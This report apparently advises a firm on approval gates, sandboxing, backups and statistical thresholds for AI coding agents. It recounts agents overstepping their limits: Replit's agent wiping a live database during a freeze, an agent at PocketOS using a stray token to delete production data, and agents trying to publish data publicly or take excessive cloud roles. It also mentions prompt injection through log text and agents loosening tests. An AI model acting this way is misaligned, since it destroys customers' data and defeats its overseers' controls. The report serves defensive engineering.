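An AI reviewer can check code only against what it knows or can read. Zietsman (2026) tested this in March by planting one bug in each of several short functions and asking models to review each function five times without being told what the function was supposed to do. Claude found textbook errors, such as a loop that ends one step too early, every time. It did worse on five bugs that broke a professional convention, finding three in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never found the fifth, a wrong method of estimating interest rates between two known points. In all five runs it raised a different concern and declared the code correct.

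In the last experiment, four AI tools reviewed five new functions. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each tool found the bug.

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
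| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One bug swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and in every run Claude insisted that the wrong values were the official ones. Tests that stated the expected result in advance caught every bug in all three experiments, but their author knew where the bugs were, so this result is a best case. The samples are also tiny, and newer models have probably learned some of these conventions.

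Monperrus proposes to cover a single model's blind spots by requiring several independent agents to agree before a change merges. In the medical result, four agents would have agreed and all been wrong. Zietsman points out that a firm's private rules are a harder case, because no model can have learned an unpublished policy.

The invoicing firm's habit of rounding tax on each line is such a rule. In the example, only the test that the agent loosened recorded it. An AI reviewer that read the new code and tests would have found them consistent, and a human reviewer who had joined the firm the week before might also have missed the problem. The remedy is therefore to write the rule down as exact tests for tax and totals, and to name a person in the code owners file who must approve any edit to those tests.

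Products now make it easy to skip human review. Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to automatically review pull requests written by its own agent (GitHub, 2026), and its approvals can count towards a merge if an administrator allows them. One company's AI could then write a change and supply the only approval. Administrators can limit the file paths that Copilot may approve, and GitHub cancels its approval when new commits arrive. Claude Ship follows an approval policy that the team writes in ordinary language and keeps in the repository. That file needs a human owner too, or an agent could propose a looser policy and then approve changes under it.

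### Verdicts for the pilot

| Code task | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, editing and testing code in the sandbox | No approval | None |
| Opening a pull request | No approval | At most 36 a week |
| Starting automated tests | No approval | The jobs can't reach any real passwords |
| Spelling and documentation | Approve | About 5 minutes; an AI reviewer records its own verdict first |
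| Minor package updates | Approve | Wait a few days and read the release notes |
| Ordinary fixes and features | Approve | A person other than the requester, about 30 minutes |
| Login, payments, tax, database, build and deployment files | The named owner approves | None |
| Merging an approved change | The approver does it | No conditions outstanding |
| Changing branch rules, code owners or agents' instructions | A person does it | A log entry for each change |

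Letting the approver merge takes a few seconds and avoids the unmet preconditions at Bashi AI. It matters more if merging also starts deployment.

Documentation changes should still need approval during the pilot, even though approval costs more than it saves under the firm's own formula. In an invented example, 2% of these changes contain a serious error, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each one missed costs 100 dollars. Approval then saves 1.20 dollars a change and costs 5. If six of the 30 weekly changes are to documentation, requiring approval loses about 23 dollars a week, or 274 dollars over the twelve-week pilot. That is roughly four and a half hours of staff time. Adding a safe exception to the branch rules, testing it and checking a sample of the changes merged without approval would take at least as long. A company with Vercel's volume of changes would recover the cost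 of the exception within days.

To prepare for that decision with little effort, the firm should run an AI reviewer in observe-only mode on documentation and package updates. In this mode, the AI reports what it would have approved but approves nothing. Anthropic advises most customers to start Claude Ship this way. The human reviewer should decide on each change before looking at the AI's verdict.

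## Keeping production out of the agent's reach

Requiring approval before a merge protects production only if the agent can't change it any other way. An agent that finds the password to the live database can alter customers' records directly, without opening a pull request for anyone to review. In two well-documented deletions, one in 2025 and one in 2026, the agent had access to production that its owner didn't know about.

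### One database for testing and live data

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database while helping him build an app. Replit gave each app a single database for both its test and live versions, so the agent could change live records while it was testing. Lemkin had assumed the two versions kept their data separately, according to his company, SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the product, and had repeated the warning to the agent eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent later attributed this to panic, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Nothing in Replit's software enforced the freeze, and a firm can fix that.

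Lemkin recovered the data by restoring an earlier saved state of the app, and The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described this feature. Anyone who loses data should read the provider's documentation or call its support desk, regardless of what the agent reports.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases for development and production, better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent can't change the app. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separate databases are the stronger fix. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current set-up, in which the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't change it.

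The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it removes a column from the development database, the next release removes that column from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the owner's approval, so the person who approves the release has to read that warning.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells the story as the company's founder. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Together they describe these events:

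1. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match.
2. The agent looked for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token gave access to everything in the account, including production.
4. The agent sent a single command to delete a storage volume, apparently to clear the mismatch. The volume held the production database.
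5. Railway's interface for programs deleted it at once. The same deletion through Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo it.

The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

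Crane complains that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. Keeping the file away from the agent would also have prevented it, and the customer could have done that without any change by Railway.

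Nobody knows how common such deletions are. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, searched 7,246 public incident reports up to May 2026 and found 65 cases in which agents had deleted data, code or cloud resources. Their employer sells data security, and a language model did much of the sorting before people reviewed it. Their summary of the PocketOS case also says recent data was permanently lost, although Railway had recovered it weeks earlier. The count shows that these deletions happen repeatedly, but the invoicing firm can't use it to estimate its own risk.

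### Five routes and how to find them

The firm should look for each of these routes before the pilot and again whenever it connects an agent to something new.

| Route | Check | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials left in a developer's environment | From the agent's account, search every readable file for production addresses, passwords and tokens | Cancel each credential found and issue one that covers only the test environment and expires |
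| A test system that shares the live database | Add an invented customer to the test system and look for it in the live one | Two databases with different passwords |
| A merge that deploys automatically | Merge a change to a code comment and see whether the live version number changes | Turn automatic deployment off or put an approval before it |
| Build scripts that hold secrets | List the credentials that each automated job can read | Keep them in a job that starts only after someone approves the release |
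| A broad cloud role for a narrow job | List what the role permits and try one action the job doesn't need | A role with only the needed permissions, granted by a person |

The search for credentials has to include old copies of the code. Wisp, which makes blogging software, lost its production database to an agent's session. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes searching the whole repository and every local working copy for the address that had made this possible. Any token found has to be cancelled, because it keeps working after the file that contains it is deleted. The firm's agents run in a sandbox, so most such files should be out of their reach, but a developer who tries an agent on a laptop bypasses it.

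One wrong setting can also let a test system destroy live data. Older versions of Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, need a spare database for planning those changes and wipe it without confirmation at the start of each run. *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database records a developer's report that an agent had supplied a live database's address as the spare. People make the same mistake. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, Railway customer yousefnijim describes passing the production address to the same Prisma command.

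Madden (2026) says in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma's newest version needs no spare database. Madden, who writes for the tool's maker, argues that warnings don't stop agents because the text often includes the option to skip them. But he concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production password. The firm should therefore keep the production database's address and password out of the agent's environment.

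Hiding production from an agent doesn't stop its code from deploying there. On Railway, an administrator can restrict an environment so that ordinary members can't see its settings or logs, but code they push still deploys to it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced an on/off switch for automatic deployment on each service connected to GitHub. The firm should check that switch even in restricted environments, since it can still be on.

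Build jobs are the hardest route to close because their purpose is to run the agent's code. Even if the agent never edits the file that defines a job, an ordinary test it writes can read any password available to that job. Madden describes a planned service that would change the live database on request, so neither the agent nor the build job would need an administrator's password, the most dangerous credential. The job would still hold a token that can request changes, so requests would need approval before the service acted on them.

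### What Anthropic's classifier blocked

Anthropic describes three actions by its own agents that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
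- Somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case, the agent then found a safer method or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't report how many harmful actions got through, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how reliably the classifier prevents it.

The blocked report and the PocketOS deletion both began when an ordinary step failed and the agent looked for another way to finish the job. The firm can have a script end the run whenever the sandbox refuses access to a credential or a production address, and let a person decide what to do next. This will interrupt some harmless tasks, but a few unfinished tasks a week do much less damage than one improvised solution in production.

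The firm needs a classifier only because the agent has permissions it could misuse. If the agent can't grant cloud roles, for example, no classifier has to stop it from granting the wrong one. Each time the classifier blocks an action, the firm should treat that as a sign that a permission is too wide, and remove the permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The firm should end the session at that point rather than ask a colleague to review the remaining actions, because people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

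### Releasing a change

The reviewer of a pull request judges whether the code is right. Before deployment, someone must also judge whether it is a good time to install the code and whether the firm could reverse it. The firm should group its approved changes into two releases a week, each with its own approval. The GitHub setting that withholds the executor's credentials can also withhold the deployment password until a named person approves.

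That person spends about 15 minutes checking that every change in the release has its approval, that somebody will be at work for the next few hours, and that the previous version is ready to reinstall. They also check whether anything alters stored data, but they don't read the code again. A renamed database column needs particular care because, on Replit, the release drops the old column and its contents if nobody confirms that the change is a rename. The job should go to whoever looks after the live systems, because the code reviewers have almost no time to spare.

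The release then goes to a small share of customers. Rao, who runs the software-testing company TestGrid, recommends choosing indicators and stop conditions before deployment. For a change to the invoice export, the firm might track how many exports fail and whether exported totals match the invoices. Any mismatch would stop the release.

Releasing a new version to a small share of customers may not reveal a rare fault. Suppose the firm has 2,000 customers and sends the new version to 5% of them, and each of those 100 customers exports invoices once a week. As in the earlier code review example, the export fails for the 2% of accounts that have no time zone on record. About 20 of the 100 customers export invoices on any one working day, and the chance that at least one export fails that day is 33%. Over a full working week, the chance is 87%.

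The firm should hold releases for a week only when they change login, payments, tax or the database, because holding every release that long would be too slow. Other changes can go to everyone after a day. It also helps to include some of the oldest accounts in the first group, since a random 5% may contain few of them. Changes to the structure of a shared database can't go to a small group first, because every customer's data is in it, so the firm has to rehearse them on a copy.

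### What going back doesn't undo

Suppose a release goes to everyone at 9 a.m. with a fault that recalculates the tax on stored invoices and emails payment reminders with the new totals. Somebody notices at 11 and reinstalls the old version in five minutes. By then the database holds 400 wrong invoices, and 250 reminders have reached the clients of the firm's customers. Reinstalling the old version stops further damage but doesn't correct the invoices or recall the emails.

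Restoring the whole database to 9 a.m. would correct the invoices but also delete everything that all 2,000 customers had entered since then, including payments and new invoices. By default, rolling back an app on Replit doesn't change its database, and restoring live data is a separate operation. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, owners on the Core plan have seven days of history for restoring live data, so they can't recover the data from before a fault that goes unnoticed for eight days.

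Restoring a backup on Railway removes any newer backups, so somebody who picks the wrong date under pressure can lose the one they needed. Copying the newer backups elsewhere first avoids this.

Three habits reduce the damage. A release that changes stored data should first save the old values in a separate table, so a script can restore those 400 invoices without touching anything else. During the first stage, the firm can hold automatic emails for an hour, except urgent ones such as password resets. When a new column replaces an old one, the old one should stay for a few weeks before a later release removes it. In the example, releasing to 5% of customers first would also have cut the damage to about 20 invoices and a dozen emails.

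### Backups the agent can't delete

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club course platform, lost his database and its automatic backups in February 2026. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a record of what it manages. That record was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no existing systems and began to create duplicates.

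Grigorev asked the agent to delete the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old record across. He didn't notice that the agent had started using it. When the agent announced that it would delete everything through Terraform, that seemed logical to him, so he let it run. The command destroyed the platform and two and a half years of students' work. Fortune (2026) also reported the case.

An approval wouldn't have helped here, since the owner watched the command and agreed with it. He had also rejected the agent's earlier advice to keep the two projects separate, because combining them would save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. The request that deleted the database also deleted its automatic backups. AWS, his cloud provider, found one backup that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later, but no firm should count on that kind of recovery.

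Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, and every night a program builds a database from the latest automatic backup and runs a simple query on it. This shows that the backup can be restored, but not that it is complete. The firm's test should also compare the number of invoices and their total value with figures it recorded the day before. Grigorev has also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that somebody with the right access can still turn it off with a command.

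For that reason the firm should keep its backups in a separate cloud account. The live system can add copies there but not delete or overwrite them, and neither the agents nor the build jobs have credentials for that account. The firm should restore one backup before the pilot starts and time it, because recovery could mean an hour of downtime or two days. The restored copy contains every customer's data, so it needs the same protection as the original.

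A working backup would have saved the finished edit that a Swedish reality series lost shortly before broadcast in 2026, whether or not an AI agent deleted it. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, newspaper sources blamed an agent with access to the production company's server. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup system, without ruling out AI.

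### Letting an agent read the logs

Some faults appear only in production. If the export fails for old accounts, the production log shows the error message and the line of code that failed, and an agent with that log could probably find the cause in minutes. If this saved a developer half an hour on each of five faults a week, refusing all access would add two and a half hours of developer work a week.

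An agent can diagnose a fault without permission to repair it. Halamish and Tokarev cite a press report that an AWS outage of about 13 hours began when a troubleshooting agent deleted and recreated part of a production environment. For databases, Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* recommends giving the agent a dedicated read-only account and keeping administrator passwords out of its reach.

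Read-only access stops the agent from deleting data but not from disclosing it. Whatever the agent reads in a log, including customers' names and invoice amounts, normally goes to the company that runs the model. Halamish and Tokarev counted 22 cases in which data or secrets ended up outside their intended boundary. Logs can also expose the agent to prompt injection, because a stranger can type instructions into the notes field of an invoice and an error may copy that text into the log.

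The firm can get most of the benefit without giving the agent access to the logs. For each fault, a script copies only the time, error type, line number, program version and a random label in place of the account number. Listing the permitted fields is safer than deleting the sensitive ones, because nobody can list every place where a customer's name might turn up. A developer checks the extract, which takes about five minutes, and puts it in the agent's sandbox. For five faults, that is 25 minutes of work to save two and a half hours. The agent's findings should go to staff, not to the public bug report.

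When an extract isn't enough, a developer should examine the live records. A firm whose customers have trusted it with their accounts would find it hard to justify copying the whole database for the agent to read, as Replit does.

| Production task | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a filtered log extract | Approve each extract | One fault at a time; the sandbox deletes it afterwards |
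| Reading raw logs or the live database | Not a job for the agent | None |
| Changing live data or its structure | Approve, and a fixed script does it | Rehearsed on a copy, with the old values saved |
| Deploying a release | Approve | Previous version ready to reinstall |
| Extending a release to all customers | Approve | No stop condition met |
| Returning to the previous version | No approval | Any developer may do it |
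| Restoring the database | A named person does it | Newer backups copied first |
| Deleting databases or backups | A person does it | Separate account for backups |
| Granting roles or creating credentials | A person does it | Narrowest role that works, with an end date |

Returning to the previous version needs no approval because waiting would prolong the damage. The exception is a release that changed the database's structure, since the old code may no longer work with it. The deployment approver should mark such releases in advance so that developers know to call somebody before reversing one.

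## Using the pilot's records to decide which approvals to drop

When the pilot ends, the firm has to decide which of its 90 weekly approvals to keep. It set them up using guessed error rates. It can replace those guesses with evidence from twelve weeks of records, but only if the records show what each review found and what happened to the output later.

### What to record for each output

This is an invented record of one proposed closure:

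| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and group | Closure, as a duplicate |
| Agent's version | The model, instructions and tools in use that day |
| Output as submitted | Close report 412 as a duplicate of 377, with a message to the customer |
| Steps | Searches and commands the agent ran |
| Verdict and reviewer | Approved by this fortnight's owner |
| Reason | "Same error message" |
| Edits | One sentence of the message reworded |
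| Review time | 40 seconds |
| What happened afterwards | The customer replied six days later; the fault was a different one; serious error |

If the log stopped at the verdict, this closure would look like a success. The reviewer only has to enter the verdict and the reason. Software can record most of the rest, and the owner fills in the last line after the customer's 14-day appeal period ends.

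Review times and edits help show whether reviewers checked the work they approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists both as evidence, along with rejection rates and second looks at a sample of reviews. If approvals are a formality, an agent has more freedom in practice than the policy allows. When a bug report closure takes three minutes to check and the reviewer approves it in 40 seconds, the reviewer may not have checked it properly. A long review time proves little, because the reviewer may have been away for part of it.

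The steps matter because many failures don't show in the output, as Huo and Pan (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. GitLab also advises keeping approvals as structured records that include the policy version that applied, so the next reviewer can look up why a colleague made an exception.

### Why the approval rate misleads

Suppose the agent proposed 480 closures in twelve weeks and the reviewers rejected ten. As with code changes, many of the rejections weren't the agent's fault. Four were for reports that a colleague had already dealt with, and in three more the closure was right but the reviewer disliked the message. Only the other three were wrong. One approved closure, shown in the table, was also wrong. The rejection rate is 2.1%, which is above the 1.9% at which requiring approval becomes worthwhile, but the rate of serious errors is 0.8%.

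The rate can also make the agent look better than it is if reviewers have stopped checking. Weber and Taneja (2026) acknowledge this in *The Digital Apprentice*, which proposes letting agents earn freedom skill by skill as people correct them less. The firm's planted errors would reveal whether reviewers had stopped checking.

One rule of thumb is to let an action run without approval once people approve about 95% of its outputs unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the rule to a single practitioner's article and notes that nobody has measured whether the threshold works. The threshold is also the same for every task. If the other 5% of closures were wrong, requiring approval would save 8 dollars for every 3 spent, so dropping it would lose the firm money.

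### The rule of three

Counting serious errors is better, but a count of zero does not prove that the error rate is zero. If an agent gets a share p of its cases wrong, the chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. An agent with a higher error rate would get n cases in a row right less than one time in 20.

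After more than about 30 cases with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is close to 3/n, where n is the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming operations with no complications. With 95% confidence, 60 clean cases put the error rate below 5% and 300 put it below 1%, but ten show only that it is below 26%.

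Under the firm's sorting rule, an approval is worth requiring when p × d × L > c, so the firm can drop it once the records show that p is below c/(d × L). That takes 3 × d × L / c clean cases. The figures for code changes and production are invented, like the others.

| Task | c | d | L | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a report | $3 | 0.8 | $200 | 1.9% | 160 | 4 weeks at 40 a week |
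| Publishing a post | $15 | 0.7 | $5,000 | 0.43% | 700 | 35 weeks at 20 a week |
| Merging a code change | $30 | 0.6 | $20,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 40 weeks at 30 a week |
| Acting on production data | $20 | 0.8 | $500,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 | 115 years at 10 a week |

### What a pilot of two or three months can show

A twelve-week pilot yields 480 closures, 240 posts and 360 code changes. Even if every post were faultless, the firm could conclude only that fewer than 1.25% of posts contain a serious error, and it needs that figure to be below 0.43% to drop approval. Of the tasks in the table, only closures could stop needing approval. Among code changes, documentation changes could also stop needing it, because on the earlier estimates they require only 36 clean cases, or six weeks at six a week.

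The test for closures requires 160 cases without an error. An agent that was wrong 3% of the time, as the firm first guessed, would pass less than 1% of the time. An agent wrong only 1% of the time, well below the break-even rate, should pass, but it would do so only about one time in five.

The firm shouldn't give up on dropping approval for closures after one mistake. It can count again at the end of the pilot, replacing the 3 with about 4.7 if there was one serious error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Over 480 closures, up to three errors still put the rate below 1.9%. With four, closures would narrowly fail and still need approval.

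The firm could drop approval for posts sooner by reducing the loss L than by waiting for more clean posts. If it emailed subscribers a day after publishing each post, and that cut L from 5,000 to 1,000 dollars, it would need 140 clean posts, or seven weeks' work, instead of 700. This depends on staff noticing errors during that day, so the firm should test whether they do before relying on the lower figure.

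### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. If a faulty release brings in 40 reports of the same bug and the agent correctly closes 39 as duplicates, those closures are closer to one success than to 39, so the firm should count the batch as one case.

The rule also depends on future work being similar to the pilot's. A pilot that runs from January to March misses the questions that arrive when Britain's tax year ends in April, and a clean record in quiet weeks is poor evidence of how well the agent will handle them.

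Finally, a clean record is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them and for how long. If the reviewer catches 80% of wrong closures and nobody notices the rest, the firm needs 200 clean closures, not 160. By the same reasoning, it needs 1,000 clean posts and 2,000 clean code changes. The extra closures take the minimum from four weeks to five, and the wait for appeals adds two, so seven weeks is more realistic for closures.

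### Deciding when to count

After a pilot with four errors, waiting another week and counting again gives a bad agent extra chances to pass. So does restarting the count after each mistake and waiting for 160 clean closures in a row. An agent with exactly the break-even error rate has a 5% chance of getting its first 160 cases right, but a 32% chance of getting 160 in a row right somewhere in 480 cases.

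*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for developers who test an agent until the results look good enough. Ordinary confidence limits are valid only if the number of tests is fixed in advance, so the paper gives limits that stay valid however often the developer checks the results. A firm without a statistician can instead write down beforehand when it will check. If it checks the first 160 closures and then, if necessary, all 480, an agent at the break-even rate has less than a 7% chance of passing.

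Li and colleagues focus mainly on kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet, since a developer can usually fix or plan for a known one. They build on a 1953 method that estimates the chance of the next case bringing something new by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If the four wrong closures had four different causes, the chance that the next closure will go wrong in a new way is about 0.8%. Four errors with one cause are more encouraging, because a single fix may remove them all.

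The firm also has to decide beforehand which outputs to group together. It can reasonably count duplicates separately from faults the agent couldn't reproduce, because it expected their error rates to differ. But if it splits the closures into ten groups afterwards and looks for clean ones, and all ten are really at the break-even rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show that choosing among many rules can take a lot of verdicts. They had one model answer questions about financial reports and a stronger one judge the answers. They then used the verdicts on a sample of answers to decide which ones could go out unreviewed, allowing no more than 5% of those to be wrong. With 1,000 verdicts, their method released answers to an average of 2.5% of new questions without review, and with 5,000 it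 released 24%. On a harder set, 800 verdicts weren't enough to release anything, although the best rule was wrong only 1.5% of the time.

The method needed so many human verdicts partly because it compared 30 possible rules and had to guard against picking one that did well by luck, and partly because most of the verdicts were on answers that the best rule would never have released. A firm that tests one rule, chosen in advance, needs far fewer verdicts. Human verdicts were still necessary, because when Cho and Sun skipped them and released answers that had scored at least 0.95 five times in a row, 5.7% were wrong.

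### Dropping the gate

If the closures pass, the firm removes their gate in stages:

1. It changes one task at a time, so that any new trouble has an obvious cause.
2. A named person signs the decision and attaches the count.
3. For the first month, the agent may close at most 20 reports a week by itself, and the other 20 still wait for the reviewer. The cap is in the same range as the 25 a week with which Next.js began.
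4. Each week someone checks ten of the unreviewed closures, which the software picks at random.
5. Every closing message invites the customer to reply, and a reply reopens the report automatically.
6. The conditions that bring the gate back are already in the software.

The cap would hold the loss to about 400 dollars a week even if the agent suddenly got a tenth of its closures wrong. Checking a sample of ten closures a week would reveal such a decline fairly quickly, with a 65% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and 88% by the end of the second. A smaller decline would take much longer to find. If the error rate rose to 3%, a week's sample would include an error only about one time in four.

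Appeals reveal errors that the sample misses, so the firm should log every appeal with its outcome. A customer's disappointment alone isn't evidence that the agent made a mistake.

Once the cap is removed, the weekly work falls from two hours of review to half an hour of checks. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help run scientific computing jobs, every job submission still needs approval. Its developers would consider dropping approval for a class of actions, such as resubmitting a job after a repair, only when the records show that the agent handles it without correction.

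Weber and Taneja also require a person's authorisation before an agent gets more freedom, but let the software reduce that freedom automatically. This is sensible, since a meeting to discuss restoring an approval requirement could take a week to arrange. Their condition that the correction rate be lower than it was three rounds earlier is less sensible, because an agent that had made no mistakes from the start could never qualify.

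### When the gate comes back

In 1943, the quality-control engineer Harold Dodge published a plan for deciding when inspectors on a production line could stop checking every item. Under the plan, they check every item until they have seen a set number of good ones in a row, then check only a fraction, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a bad one (Hryniewicz, 2011, *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*).

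Hryniewicz considers that last step the plan's weakest point, and the firm's numbers support this view. Suppose the agent gets 1% of closures wrong and the firm checks one in four. The firm would find an error about once in 400 closures. By Dodge's formula, it would then have to review another 400 on average before finding 160 correct ones in a row. An agent with an acceptable error rate would therefore spend about half its time under full review.

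Dodge later co-wrote a more lenient version, in which inspectors return to full inspection only if a second bad item turns up soon after the first. The firm could restore the gate if it finds another serious error among the next 20 closures it checks. That would happen after 18% of first errors if the error rate is 1%, and after 88% if it is 10%. The firm should restore the gate at once if the agent closes a security report or a report from a customer who can't send invoices, because the loss would be far above 200 dollars.

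When the firm reinstates an approval requirement, someone has to find out why it was needed again. Weber and Taneja distinguish between an agent that has got worse and people who have changed how they work or make judgements. If the firm now classifies a type of report as a bug when it used to call it expected behaviour, the agent's instructions need rewriting, but the model may be fine.

### When to restart the count

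A clean record applies only to the system that produced it. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), an international standard for factory inspection, applies its rules for stricter or lighter checks separately to each producer and each production process. For the firm, a new model, new instructions, new tools or a new type of work counts as a new process, so the approval requirement returns and the firm starts its count again from zero.

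Suppliers change models often enough for this to matter. According to Stark, the software company Ona, which has let an agent approve low-risk code changes since March 2026, treats swapping the AI model as a material change to its approval policy. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for keeping evidence on coding agents, automatically withdraws an agent's autonomy if its results worsen after a model upgrade. The firm should be stricter and restore the gate as soon as the model changes, because by the time results worsen, customers have already received the wrong closures.

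The firm needn't restart every count when it changes the agent's instructions. For example, new instructions on the tone of blog posts don't affect bug report closures. It also helps to make small changes together between counting periods, since weekly edits would keep restarting the counts before they finish.

Before switching, the firm can run the new version in preview on old reports whose right answers it knows. Staff then need to read only the cases where the two versions disagree. A bad result is reason enough to stay with the old version, but a good result is weaker evidence for switching, because staff probably wrote the instructions with those reports in mind.

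If the firm restarts the count with each new model and changes models every three months, it will never reach the 35 weeks of posts or 40 weeks of code changes in the table. It would need more volume, a smaller loss per error or a narrower task.

### Does this delay useful automation?

Requiring human approval can delay work and demand more attention than reviewers have. Customer.io, which makes messaging software, reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that code changes used to wait a median of 3.5 hours for approval, and that those its AI approves now take 33 minutes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with more than 80% of the increase attributed to AI agents, while reviewers' attention did not grow to match.

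Changes that went through Meta's automated system had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But the system accepts only changes it has already judged low risk, so these changes would have done better even if the automated review had caught nothing.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) make a statistical version of the complaint in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, pointing out that the rule of three leaves out everything known before the count began. In their example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction. The rule puts the risk below 1.8%, although the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a reasonable starting estimate based on the old agent, the limit falls to 0.11%. They prefer to base decisions on the average of the plausible error rates instead of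 a near-worst case.

Someone who starts out thinking that every error rate is equally likely would expect an error rate of 1/(n + 2) after n cases without an error. On that estimate, the firm would need 52 error-free cases to drop approval for closures, 232 for posts and 399 for code changes. It could stop requiring approval for posts at the end of a twelve-week pilot with no errors.

The argument is persuasive for closures because a mistake costs 200 dollars, the customer can appeal, and the weekly cap limits the damage. After 52 clean closures, the firm could reasonably start allowing closures without prior approval on a small scale, though it should still check more of them than it would after 160 clean ones.

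The case for the shorter count is weaker for posts and code. Waiting for the longer count would cost about $7,000 in extra reviews for posts and $24,000 for code, each a little more than the cost of one serious error. That is worth paying because the loss figures are guesses and the pilot is too short to show the rarest disasters. The firm also has no close equivalent of the old contrast agent, since Next.js's record comes from a different agent whose work maintainers had read first.

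Firms with less work take longer to collect 1,200 cases, and they also have fewer reviews to save by dropping approval. At Vercel's rate of more than 400 code changes a week, collecting them takes about three weeks, while the invoicing firm needs 40 weeks.

Some companies have acted on much less evidence than the table shows is needed. Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 code changes that its AI approved, and reverted none of them. By the rule of three, the rate of changes bad enough to revert could still have been almost 3%. At the firm's review cost and catch rate, a rate that high would justify dropping approval only if a serious error cost less than about 1,700 dollars. This may well be true of the small changes that Intercom's agent accepts, but not of a change to how the firm calculates tax.
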